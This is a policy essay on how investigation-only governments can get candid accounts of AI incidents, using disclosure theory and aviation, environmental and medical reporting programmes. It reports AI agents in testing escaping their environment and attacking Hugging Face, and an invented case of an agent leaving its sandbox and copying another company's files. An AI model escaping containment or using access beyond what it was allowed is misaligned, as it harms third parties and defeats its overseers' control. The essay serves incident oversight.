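# What governments can do after an AI incident when they hold investigative powers only

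## What it means to hold investigative powers only

An AI incident is an event in which the development, testing or use of an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. A government with investigation-only power can gather facts, publish findings and give advice after an incident, but it has no authority to order a remedy or punish the harm, for example by fining the company that built the system. Accident investigators in transport have worked on these terms for decades, and Japan's AI law follows a similar pattern. The value of these powers depends heavily on whether companies tell investigators the truth, and a company that has just had an incident has obvious reasons to withhold information.

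This became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and the agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI describes the inquiry that followed as limited and voluntary.

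A government that cannot fine anyone can still question the company and everyone else involved, inspect premises and records where a law or the company allows it, publish its findings, name the company and warn people who use the product. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that reviewed major cybersecurity incidents, could get facts only by asking questions. People from about 100 organisations spoke to it during its first two reviews, according to *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), an explainer from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The board no longer sits; it was dismissed soon after publishing a scathing report on Microsoft, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Federal Cyber Safety Review Board Sacked*.

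It can also recommend changes to the company or to another part of the state. The review board urged the regulator of US phone companies to act against SIM swapping, in which a criminal moves a victim's phone number to another SIM card, and the regulator adopted rules in November 2023. The government can also refer the case to an agency that can impose sanctions, unless its own rules forbid it. The Dutch Safety Board, which investigates nearly all kinds of accidents, gives police and prosecutors nothing except in cases of murder, manslaughter, hostage-taking or terrorism. Finally, the government can propose a law. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan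 bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

### Two kinds of penalty

Saying that an investigator has "no sanctions" can mean that it has no penalty for the harm or that it has no penalty for non-cooperation. A penalty for the harm is a fine, ban or prosecution for causing the incident or breaking a safety duty. A penalty for non-cooperation is a fine or prosecution for refusing to answer, lying or destroying evidence, regardless of who caused the incident. For example, a driver who hits a parked car may be fined once for careless driving and again for refusing to give the police a name.

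Some investigators cannot penalize anyone for the harm they investigate, but can go to court to enforce their demands for evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, cannot fine an airline for a crash. It can issue a subpoena, a formal order to testify or hand over evidence. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, if someone disobeys a subpoena, the board can sue in a federal district court, which can order them to comply and punish disobedience of that order as contempt. Because the punishment is for defying the court, even a company with no responsibility for the crash could incur it.

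Other investigators can neither punish a breach nor compel an answer. The Cyber Safety Review Board was one example. Japan's AI law also prescribes no penalties, as Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan* points out. Article 16 of the law provides for analysis of harmful cases, followed by guidance and advice. General criminal law can fill part of this gap. In the United States, people can refuse to answer a federal agency that has no power to demand an answer, but knowingly making a false statement to it on a material point is a crime.

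A fine for the harm gives a company a reason to hide what happened, while a fine for refusing to answer questions gives it a reason to talk. So when an inquiry "without sanctions" gets thin answers, heavier fines for the harm would not necessarily have produced better ones.

### Four levels of power

Powers to gather facts range from voluntary requests, the weakest, to on-site investigations. The Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023) made the board's duties "solely advisory" and allowed its public reports to include non-public information only with the written consent of whoever controlled it. A company could therefore decline to answer, or answer but refuse to let the board publish any non-public information in its answer. The charter gave the board $3.2 million and seven full-time staff.

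The next level up is a legal duty to cooperate with no consequence for refusing. Under Article 7 of Japan's AI law, available in English as Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), businesses using AI "must cooperate" with government measures, while universities and citizens need only endeavour to. Article 25 lets the AI Strategic Headquarters, a cabinet body chaired by the Prime Minister, ask anyone for help that it finds particularly necessary. The law sets no consequence for failing to cooperate under Article 7 or refusing a request under Article 25.

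The NTSB's subpoena belongs to the third level, a demand that a court will enforce. The fourth level is entry with seizure of evidence. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *For safety* (2023), the board's investigators may enter any location, with police help if necessary, except a home whose resident objects. They may demand information, copy data, and take documents or objects away for a short time if they give a written receipt. Everyone must cooperate with their reasonable requests, though people with a professional duty of secrecy may refuse. Under the board's founding Act, in the English translation hosted by the Nippon Foundation, the board can also have a summons served on a witness and, if the witness stays away, ask the public prosecutor for a warrant to bring that person in.

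| Level of power | Body | Legal basis | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary request | US Cyber Safety Review Board (dismissed) | Charter of 2023, section 4 | Nothing |
| Duty to cooperate, no penalty | Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters | AI law, Articles 7 and 25 | The company breaks a duty, with no penalty |
| Demand enforceable in court | US National Transportation Safety Board | 49 U.S.C. § 1113 | Court order, then contempt |
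| Entry with seizure of evidence | Dutch Safety Board | Kingdom Act, Articles 36 to 40 | Investigators enter, with police if necessary |

The lower rows overlap. A later section of the same title of the U.S. Code also lets NTSB staff enter accident sites, inspect electronic records and require manufacturers to hand over recorder and design data. The Dutch board is the clearer example of the fourth level because it may enter almost any building.

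None of the four can punish a company for the harm, not even the Dutch board, which has the strongest powers to find facts. Under its Act, published in the Staatsblad (2004), the Dutch state gazette, the board's sole purpose is to prevent future incidents. Courts may not use the statements it collects as evidence in criminal, disciplinary or civil cases.

### What counts as a candid account

A candid account of an incident is prompt, complete and accurate, and includes some information the company volunteered. An investigator can check these qualities only against evidence the company does not control, and each quality requires different evidence.

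To judge promptness, an investigator needs to know when the incident happened and when the company knew about it. The victim's server records usually show the first date. The second is much harder to get because the evidence is in the company's own alerts and messages. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the core of the attack began on 8 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July. That was one day after discovery but thirteen days after the attack began, so a judgment of OpenAI's promptness depends heavily on the discovery date. That date comes from OpenAI's own report, in which the company also conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

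Checking whether a company's records are complete requires a list of the records that should exist, drawn up by someone outside the company. OpenAI's 37-page report left out the prompt, the written instructions its researchers gave the agents. Forlini could spot the gap because the test, a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, comes with standard prompt templates that companies can use or alter. Hugging Face's shorter report included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's included no code. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a further 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, and the activity that led to the breach began in May.

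To check that a fact is accurate, the investigator needs a second source for it. Outside analysis by METR raised the estimated number of agents that attacked Hugging Face over six days from one or two to about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). But METR worked with about 1,300 agent transcripts that OpenAI supplied, so much of the evidence was not independent. Hugging Face's own server records would be a better check.

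Whether a company volunteered information depends on who had already asked for it and what the law already required. The investigator therefore needs a dated record of every question put to the company. The break-in was already public when OpenAI disclosed whose agents had done it. OpenAI also informed European regulators, but this is weaker evidence of openness if the law required it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act.

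After an incident, companies often say that they "cooperated fully with the authorities". This can be true of a company that fails all four tests, because cooperating only means responding to requests. A company can cooperate by answering three narrow questions on the last permitted day, using records it picked itself. The statement does not show when the company knew about the incident, what it left out, or whether it volunteered anything. Praise from an investigator is better evidence. METR thanked OpenAI for the transcripts and for access to staff, and called this "an excellent precedent", but it could vouch only for the material it saw, which came from a week that OpenAI had chosen.

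### One incident at four levels

An invented case illustrates the differences between the levels. Alder, an AI developer, is testing an agent on hacking exercises in a sealed environment. On 3 March the agent finds a way onto the internet, logs in to the servers of another company, Birch, with a leaked password, and copies customer files for two days. An alert goes off at Alder on 4 March, and an engineer closes it as a false alarm. An earlier version of the agent also got out in February, but nobody outside the test team knows about it. Birch notices the strange logins on 10 March and tells the government.

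With a voluntary request, the government gets most of its facts from Birch: the dates of the logins, the password and the list of copied files. Alder confirms that the agent was its own and, in a two-page reply, blames a faulty setting, since corrected. It does not disclose the agent's instructions, the alert or the February escape. If the government works under terms like those of the Cyber Safety Review Board, it cannot publish the non-public parts of Alder's reply without Alder's consent.

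A duty to cooperate affects how a company responds more than it changes the government's legal position. Alder's lawyers would rather not have a refusal on record, so they add a timeline and a paraphrase of the agent's instructions. The timeline starts on 10 March, the day Birch noticed the incident, but officials can see from Birch's records that it should start a week earlier. They cannot find out what Alder knew during that week unless Alder chooses to tell them.

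With a demand enforceable in court, investigators can find out what happened that week. They order Alder to produce the exact instructions, every alert from 1 to 10 March and the team's messages, and they question the engineer under oath. They learn that the alert went off and that the engineer dismissed it. They learn what happened in February only if somebody thinks to ask about earlier tests. Evidence may also be lost while Alder contests the order. If its systems delete activity logs (time-stamped records of what an agent received, produced and did) after thirty days, the log for 3 March will be deleted on 2 April unless someone has ordered Alder to keep it.

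The threat of such an order may often be enough to get a company to cooperate. Rob Silvers, then a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, said the NTSB "almost never uses" its subpoena power because it gets cooperation anyway, The Record reported. Silvers wanted the same power for the Cyber Safety Review Board, so he had an interest in saying so, but his reasoning is plausible. Alder's lawyers know what follows a refusal, so they may well send the alert records at the first request.

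Investigators with a right of entry can go to Alder's offices on 12 March and copy the activity logs before the deletion date. They can then compare the logs with Birch's records line by line. Because they have all the logs instead of a selection, they have a good chance of finding out what happened in February, even though they didn't know to ask about it. They now have nearly all the facts and can check Alder's own account against them.

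Alder's lawyers could still contest an investigation under Dutch law. The Act defines an "incident" as death, injury, or damage to an object or the environment, or the risk of these (translation hosted by the Nippon Foundation, 2004), and copied files do not clearly fit that definition. The board must normally decide within five days of an incident whether to investigate. Birch noticed only after seven, so the board would have to rely on the exception for facts that come to light later. Sending police to Alder's premises would also help little if Alder keeps its logs on rented servers in another country or never recorded what the agent did.

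## Why firms report their own failures: theory and field studies

At every level of power in the Alder example, the company's lawyers had to decide how much to tell the government. Economists have studied decisions like this since about 1980, and one of their first results was that, under certain conditions, a company will reveal everything it knows even though nobody can force it to. Those conditions often don't hold after an AI incident, but the reasons why help show what a government without sanctions can still change.

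### Why silence can look like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller cannot lie on the label but can be vague or leave it blank. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". They should assume that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best by printing the true number.

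The same reasoning applies to an incident. Suppose an AI company has caused $0, $25 million, $50 million, $75 million or $100 million in damage, and the public thinks all five are equally likely. The company knows the figure and can either prove it or say nothing, but it cannot lie. Customers and investors then punish it by an amount equal to the damage they believe it caused.

1. If every company in this position kept quiet, the public would assume the average, $50 million. A company that had caused $0 or $25 million of damage would do better by publishing the figure.
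2. Once those companies publish, silence means $50 million, $75 million or $100 million, which averages $75 million. A company with $50 million of damage now does better by publishing too.
3. Silence now means $75 million or $100 million, an average of $87.5 million, so the company with $75 million publishes.
4. Only a company with $100 million of damage has no reason to publish, and its silence gives it away.

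Economists call this "unraveling" because the best companies stop benefiting from silence first, followed by each of the others in turn. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved a similar result for "games of persuasion", in which someone with a stake in a decision chooses which facts to show the decision-maker. One example was a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. In equilibrium, the regulator assumes that anything missing is bad for the firm, so the firm discloses everything. In theory, an investigator with no power to punish could get a full account by treating every gap as bad news and publishing that conclusion.

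Milgrom himself pointed out that the result depends on a strong assumption, that the regulator can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Investigators of AI incidents usually can't check it. Standard templates revealed that a prompt was missing from OpenAI's report, but nobody outside a company has a template that would show which internal messages are missing.

Milgrom also considered a decision-maker who can take in only a limited number of facts. In the equilibrium he described, the seller shows exactly that number and chooses the most favourable ones. This is a realistic worry with AI agents, because their activity logs can be far too long for anyone to read in full. If an investigator asks a company for a manageable selection, the company will probably choose the entries that make it look best.

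People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player had information and could reveal or withhold it, and another player had to guess what it was. Players revealed favourable information and tended to withhold unfavourable information. Many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. If this carries over to incidents, a permanent investigative body that sees many cases should interpret a company's silence better than journalists or customers who see one or two a year. But the experiment was a simple laboratory game, and investigators may not get the same feedback, because they may never learn what a company left out.

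Industries also act as if companies can benefit from staying silent. In 1998 the National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a rule requiring restaurants in Los Angeles County to display their hygiene grades. If everyone already assumed the worst about silent companies, nearly all companies would be happy to disclose, and few would fight a law requiring it.

### When the company might not know

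Companies can also stay silent when outsiders don't know whether they have anything to report. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. In one model from this work, investors can't tell whether the manager has the information, and a manager who doesn't have it can't prove that. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, set out this model and a 1988 refinement by Jung and Kwon.

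The incident example shows how it works. Let u be the chance that the company has not yet worked out how much damage it caused. The public should then estimate the damage behind a silence as a weighted average of two groups, companies that don't know and companies that are hiding something:

estimated damage = (u × average damage + (1 − u) × h × average damage among hiders) ÷ (u + (1 − u) × h)

Here h is the share of informed companies that hide. Suppose u is 0.5, and companies with $75 million or $100 million of damage hide, so h is 0.4. The average among hiders is $87.5 million, and the formula gives (25 + 17.5) ÷ 0.7, or about $61 million. Both companies do better by staying silent, since disclosure would cost them more than $61 million. A company with $50 million of damage still publishes, because disclosure costs it less than that. Unraveling has stopped partway, with the companies that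 had the worst incidents staying silent alongside those that don't know their damage.

If u falls to 0.1, only the company with $100 million of damage still hides it, and the public estimates a silent company's damage at about $82 million. So the more believable it is that a company doesn't know what happened, the more a company that does know can hide.

Companies can often believably claim that they did not know about an AI incident. OpenAI says it took twelve days to discover its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. During that time, an outsider could not have told whether the company was unaware or was keeping quiet. Alder's engineer dismissed the alert, so Alder could say with some justification that "the company" did not know.

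A law that punishes withholding can make this problem worse. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compared a duty to disclose with a system in which firms choose whether to disclose. The duty is better for consumers if the firm's knowledge is fixed. But firms investigate their products more when they can withhold bad results, so a duty to disclose can leave everyone knowing less. They found the same for firms that are liable only when negligent. Firms that must pay for harm regardless of fault are indifferent about disclosing, so for them the two systems are equivalent.

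An AI company could investigate less by running fewer tests, keeping shorter logs or not following up odd alerts. A government that penalizes companies for hiding what they know therefore also needs some rule about what they must record, because otherwise companies can comply most easily by having nothing to hand over.

### When disclosure feeds lawsuits

Unraveling also stops early if disclosure itself is costly. Smith's notes trace this idea to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983), who added a fixed cost of disclosure to the basic model. The cost could come from verifying the information or from revealing a secret to competitors. After an incident, the main cost may be legal, because a detailed account of which alert went off, who saw it and why that person ignored it is close to what a plaintiff needs to prove negligence.

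Suppose publishing adds $20 million in legal costs, and every company knows its own damage. If they all start out keeping quiet, the companies with $0, $25 million and $50 million of damage still end up publishing. The company with $75 million would lose $95 million by publishing and $87.5 million by keeping quiet, so it and the company with $100 million keep quiet.

Companies may also disclose bad news because investors could sue them for withholding it. Smith lists this fear, along with the wish for a reputation for openness, among the reasons managers volunteer bad news more often than the standard models predict. According to Smith, a 2020 paper by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma found that models of voluntary disclosure cannot explain how often managers forecast bad results. The models may therefore underestimate disclosure by companies that expect to deal with the same investors, customers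 and regulators for years, as most frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) do.

A company may also gain by delaying its report when related information will become public anyway, because it can first see what that information contains. For example, a company that suspects its AI agent broke into another firm's servers might wait to see how much the victim works out. Its report would then be late, even if it were complete.

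### Self-reporting when a regulator can punish

None of these models includes a regulator that can impose fines. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which the authorities catch only some offenders. They found two advantages. The authorities save money because they don't have to detect offenders who report themselves, and those offenders face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

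A firm has reason to report its own failure if doing so lowers the penalty it expects. Suppose the fine for a leak is $100,000 and the regulator catches one leak in five. A firm that keeps quiet pays $20,000 per leak on average. If the regulator fines firms that report their own leaks $19,000, a firm saves $1,000 on average by reporting. The expected penalty for leaking has hardly changed, so firms are still about as careful as before, and the regulator can spend its time on the firms that kept quiet.

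A reduced fine encourages companies to report their own failures only because they would otherwise face a larger one. A government that can only investigate can't penalize a company for the harm, so it has no penalty to reduce. It has to find another way to make hiding a failure worse for the company than reporting it.

### A simple rule for when to disclose

A rule of thumb brings these points together. A company that knows about an incident discloses it if

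D < p(H + S)

D is what the company loses by disclosing, for example through lawsuits, lost customers and staff time. The letter p stands for the chance that the facts emerge anyway. H is what the company loses if they do, and S is any penalty for having hidden them. The right-hand side is therefore the expected loss from hiding them.

Suppose D is 10, H is 15, p is 0.3 and S is 0, with the costs in millions of dollars. The expected cost of hiding is 0.3 × 15, or 4.5. This is less than 10, so the company hides the incident. The table shows the effect of changing one term at a time.

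| Situation | D | p | H | S | p(H + S) | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.3 | 15 | 0 | 4.5 | Hide |
| Penalty for hiding | 10 | 0.3 | 15 | 30 | 13.5 | Disclose |
| Facts more likely to emerge | 10 | 0.8 | 15 | 0 | 12 | Disclose |
| Disclosure costs less | 4 | 0.3 | 15 | 0 | 4.5 | Disclose |

The company discloses if S rises above about 18.3, p rises above two-thirds or D falls below 4.5, with the other terms at their starting values. A government can make any of these changes without fining the company for the incident itself. It can raise S with a penalty for non-cooperation, raise p by getting independent access to activity logs, and lower D with use restrictions, which keep what a company tells investigators out of court or the press.

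The rule also shows why such a fine can backfire. Suppose the government fines the company 20 for the incident whenever it learns the facts, from the company or anyone else. D rises from 10 to 30, but the expected cost of hiding rises only from 4.5 to 10.5, because a company that hides has a 70 percent chance of never paying the fine. The expected saving from hiding therefore grows from 5.5 to 19.5.

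If the government waives the fine for companies that report themselves, the cost of disclosing (D) stays at 10 while the expected cost of hiding is still 10.5, so the company discloses. A fine of the same size now encourages disclosure instead of discouraging it, because only companies that don't report themselves can be fined. The waiver turns a penalty for the harm into something close to a penalty for hiding it.

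The rule treats disclosure as a yes-or-no choice, but companies usually choose how much to tell. A company may well disclose an incident promptly and leave out its most embarrassing cause. The rule also assumes that the company knows all four numbers, although p in particular is a guess, and people who hope a problem will go away may guess low. Finally, it treats p as fixed, when a company can lower it by deleting logs or telling fewer people.

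More fundamentally, the rule treats a company as a single person, but the engineer who ignored an alert, the manager who approved the test and the shareholders have different things to lose. A disclosure that is good for the company can end the career of the person who would have to make it. Some companies also disclose because their leaders think it is right or want others to avoid the same accident. This motive can be included in the rule as a lower D, but the rule can't predict which companies' leaders will have it.

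### Denmark's aviation law

Denmark has tried both publicity and confidentiality in aviation within a few years. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director at the Danish civil aviation authority, the freedom of information act forced the authority in 1997 to reveal the contents of reports on safety problems. Airlines and other operators complained, and the accident investigation bureau stopped giving the authority supplementary information. In 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996.

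In 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously changed the law to create a new system for reporting safety problems in civil aviation. Denmark described the system in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. The law made it illegal to fail to report, and illegal for the authorities to release reports. Prosecutors could not use a report against the individual who had filed it. The system covered faults and irregularities that had affected safety, or might have, but had not led to an accident or to what the rules called an "aircraft incident".

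Over the first two years, reports about flight operations rose by more than 75 percent compared with the old system. The authority also began to receive many air traffic reports of a kind nobody had filed before. In 2002 it received 3,617 reports of all types, about 69 percent of them on flights and 24 percent on air traffic. The increase lasted, with the total reaching 20,722 by March 2007, an average of about 3,700 a year.

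These figures are impressive, but they come from the authority that ran the system, and Denmark had no comparison group. The 2003 paper also does not give the year of its baseline. If the baseline was the low level after the 1997 release, a 75 percent rise would bring flight reports back to only about 88 percent of their 1996 level. Part of the increase may therefore have been a recovery from the earlier drop.

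The Danish law also made three changes at once: it promised confidentiality, promised protection from prosecution, and made silence illegal. In terms of the rule, the first two lowered D and the third raised S. Nobody can tell from the totals how much each change contributed. The fall in 1998 is cleaner evidence on confidentiality, because the main change then was the release of the reports.

More reports don't necessarily mean more candour about each event, and fewer reports can mean that safety has improved. Reports of private planes entering runways without permission rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, after a campaign about the problem, and then fell to 9 by 2006. Christensen attributes the fall to a gradual improvement in safety, which is plausible, but reports would also have fallen if pilots had lost interest in reporting.

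In the Netherlands, by contrast, police prosecuted three air traffic controllers in 2000 over a 1998 runway incident at Schiphol airport. Flight International cited the Dutch air traffic agency's account of incident reporting after the prosecution as evidence that punishing staff discourages them from reporting incidents. This is one agency's account of its own staff, but it fits the Danish experience.

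### The US Aviation Safety Reporting System

The United States separated the people who collect reports from the people who can punish pilots. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing about six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Christensen says the crash led to the first American reporting system.

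The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, began its Aviation Safety Reporting Program in 1975. Pilots had reason not to report their own violations to the FAA, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and a pilot can't rely on it after another recent violation.

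NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received well over a million reports, so many people will evidently describe their own mistakes in return for protection from penalties. But that number does not come from a controlled study. Pilots choose what to report, and nobody knows how many violations go unreported, so NASA warns readers not to use the reports to estimate how common a problem is. The protection also gives pilots a reason to report any mistake that someone else may have noticed. An air traffic controller's radar often records the same error, so the probability of detection is often already high when the pilot decides whether to report.

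### Companies reporting to the US environmental regulator

Both aviation programmes rely on reports from individuals. The best evidence on companies comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which adopted its Audit Policy in 1995. Stafford explains in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* that the policy reduces or eliminates civil penalties for violations that a facility finds through a documented self-audit, discloses and corrects within 60 days. Kaplow and Shavell had analysed this kind of discount in 1994.

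In *Coerced Confessions*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) built a comprehensive data set on the policy to study how enforcement affects the decision to disclose. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently experienced inspections or other enforcement measures, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. Both findings fit the rule, because a recent inspection raises p by making a company think the regulator will find the problem anyway, and immunity lowers D.

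The data can't settle whether inspections lead firms to disclose violations, because regulators don't choose facilities to inspect at random, and the ones they choose may have more violations to disclose. A 2006 analysis of the same policy by other researchers found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions made companies more likely to use it. The case that enforcement encourages self-reporting is therefore reasonable but not overwhelming.

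Some economists suspect that companies use the policy to disclose minor violations but keep quiet about major ones, because the discount is not worth the trouble of confessing to a major one. A regulator could then receive many honest reports and still miss the major violations. However, Short found that firms that promise to police themselves do comply better under certain conditions, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*.

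### Telling patients about medical errors

Hospitals traditionally said little after a medical error because they feared being sued. The University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about errors in 2001 and had its full programme in place by 2003. It investigated each error and explained to the patient what had happened, then offered compensation if it judged that its care had been at fault, or defended its staff if it judged the care reasonable.

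*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2010) compares a hospital's claims from 1995 to 2007. After the hospital fully implemented the program, new claims for compensation fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. Lawsuits fell from about 2.1 to 0.75, and the typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95. The hospital also spent less on compensation and legal fees.

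Malpractice claims also declined across Michigan in the later part of this period, and Kachalia and colleagues said that a before-and-after study couldn't prove that disclosure caused the drop in the hospital's claims. Still, the results count against the common legal advice that admitting a mistake must lead to more lawsuits. In terms of the rule, a hospital's lawyers may overestimate D. The study did not measure candour, since nobody checked the hospital's explanations against independent evidence.

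Michigan's situation was also unusually favourable. The health system employed its own doctors and insured itself, so it could disclose without persuading an outside insurer, and it kept any savings. Patients often already knew that something had gone wrong.

### What carries over to AI firms

The Danish and NASA programmes protect individuals, while the EPA and Michigan programmes concern an organization's own liability. This difference limits what an AI regulator can borrow from aviation. Hudson's *Drawing the Line* lists reasons people in aviation keep quiet: they fear looking unprofessional, bringing news their superiors don't want to hear, or being prosecuted for something they volunteered. A promise not to prosecute addresses only the last of these fears, and it does very little for their employer. If Alder's engineer had immunity, Alder would still face a lawsuit from Birch and awkward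 questions from its customers.

The finding from the EPA's experience most likely to apply to AI companies is that firms disclose more of their own failures when they expect them to be discovered anyway. An investigator with a right of entry might create that expectation, but an official who can only request information by letter probably can't. However, the EPA's inspectors could also bring penalties for the violations they found, and Short and Toffel's results don't show whether inspections would have worked as well without those penalties.

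Michigan's results are harder to apply to AI companies. A hospital can tell one patient about an error and settle with them, but an escaped AI agent may harm hundreds of companies at once, some of them in other countries. If the AI company apologizes to one, all the others can use the apology as evidence. Settling early might still be cheaper for an AI company than years in court, but hospital studies can't establish that.

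Reports to Denmark's aviation authority fell by half after it had to release them, yet publication is one of the few ways a government without sanctions can put pressure on a company. Denmark dealt with this by publishing anonymous annual summaries. That works in a country with around 1,700 registered aircraft and thousands of reports a year, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and anyone who follows the industry could often guess which of them a summary described. An AI regulator may have to choose between publishing accounts of major incidents that name the company and collecting many small reports in confidence, unless it keeps the two systems separate, as aviation authorities do with accidents and minor errors.

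Protecting individuals could nonetheless affect companies indirectly, by giving staff a safe way to tell the government what their employer is hiding. Only the test team at Alder knew about the escape in February. Suppose that ten people knew, and that with legal protection each had a one in ten chance of telling the government. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about 65 percent. Combined with the original 30 percent chance that the facts would emerge in some other way, this raises p to about 0.76. The expected cost of hiding becomes 11.3, which is more than the 10 that disclosure would cost, so Alder would do better to report the escape itself. Real colleagues don't decide independently, and a loyal or frightened team may all keep quiet. But Alder can't be sure that they will, which gives it a reason to report.

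## Accident investigation boards that assign no blame

Denmark's and NASA's reporting systems mostly collect reports of small errors. Crashes go to accident investigation boards, which can usually demand evidence instead of waiting for someone to volunteer it. These boards have dealt with large companies for decades, so they offer the longest record of what companies tell an investigator who cannot fine them for the harm.

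### The law behind the boards

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Investigators can still identify a mechanic's mistake as a cause of a crash, because the annex's definition of "causes" does not imply fault. Each country must have an independent investigation authority and keep the authority's work separate from any proceedings to assign blame.

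Annex 13 also protects some records, including cockpit recordings and witness statements. A country may release them for purposes other than accident investigation only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. In 2013 ICAO's assembly called for better protection of accident records, and stricter rules applied from November 2016. The annex does not stop the police from investigating the same crash, but they may have to interview the pilot themselves instead of using the statement given to accident investigators.

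In the United States, the investigator is the NTSB, and federal courts can enforce its subpoenas. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly conceals or withholds part of a crashed civil aircraft without authority can go to prison for up to ten years. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a separate crime, with a maximum sentence of twenty years. The NTSB's own fines are much milder. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 831* (2021), a company that broke certain duties, such as preserving wreckage, faced a maximum fine of $1,742 for each day of the violation. A full year would have cost about $636,000, a small sum for a company like Boeing.

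US law also restricts how courts can use an investigation. The U.S. Code keeps every part of a Board report out of lawsuits for damages over the accident. A litigant can get an unpublished cockpit recording only if a judge has reviewed it privately and decided that a fair trial requires it. But neither rule covers the underlying facts. The NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which company staff sign before they join an investigation, warns that factual information from the investigation may end up in litigation. A family suing Boeing therefore can't show a jury the Board's conclusions, but it can use the factory records behind them.

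These restrictions lower the cost of disclosure (D in the rule for when companies disclose) only slightly. If manufacturers cooperate with the NTSB, protection from lawsuits is unlikely to be their main reason. The NTSB can publish a company's confidential commercial information when necessary to support a key finding, after giving ten days' notice, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board needed the company's written consent.

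Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) can also demand evidence, and obstructing its inspectors is an offence. But British courts set different limits on how its material can be used in other proceedings. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), a lawsuit over a passenger's death in a vintage biplane, the Court of Appeal allowed the AAIB's report as evidence despite arguments that this would make witnesses less open. The courts protect witness interviews more strongly than reports. After a jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed 11 people, the High Court let police have the cockpit footage but not the pilot's interviews with the AAIB.

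The NTSB does roughly the reverse. It often publishes interview transcripts, but the law bars the use of its conclusions in damages suits. Aviation investigators can work under either arrangement, which suggests that neither is essential.

### An NTSB inquiry from start to finish

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines Flight 5342 collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for a year, following its usual steps for a major accident.

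An aircraft's operator must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident, and this notice begins the inquiry. The operator must also file a written report within ten days, with statements from any crew members well enough to give one. Until the NTSB takes custody of the wreckage, the operator may move it only to rescue people, protect the public or prevent further damage. The operator must keep its flight recorders and every internal document about the accident. This duty applies before anyone asks for the records, so an airline can't lawfully let them expire while its lawyers contest a subpoena, as Alder could with its activity logs.

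Investigators then secure the physical evidence. Airliners carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound, both built to survive a crash. The NTSB alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence or extracts data from it, so a manufacturer can't examine a broken part first. In Washington, crews lifted the helicopter out of the Potomac River on 6 February, and the NTSB's laboratory examined the airliner's voice recorder.

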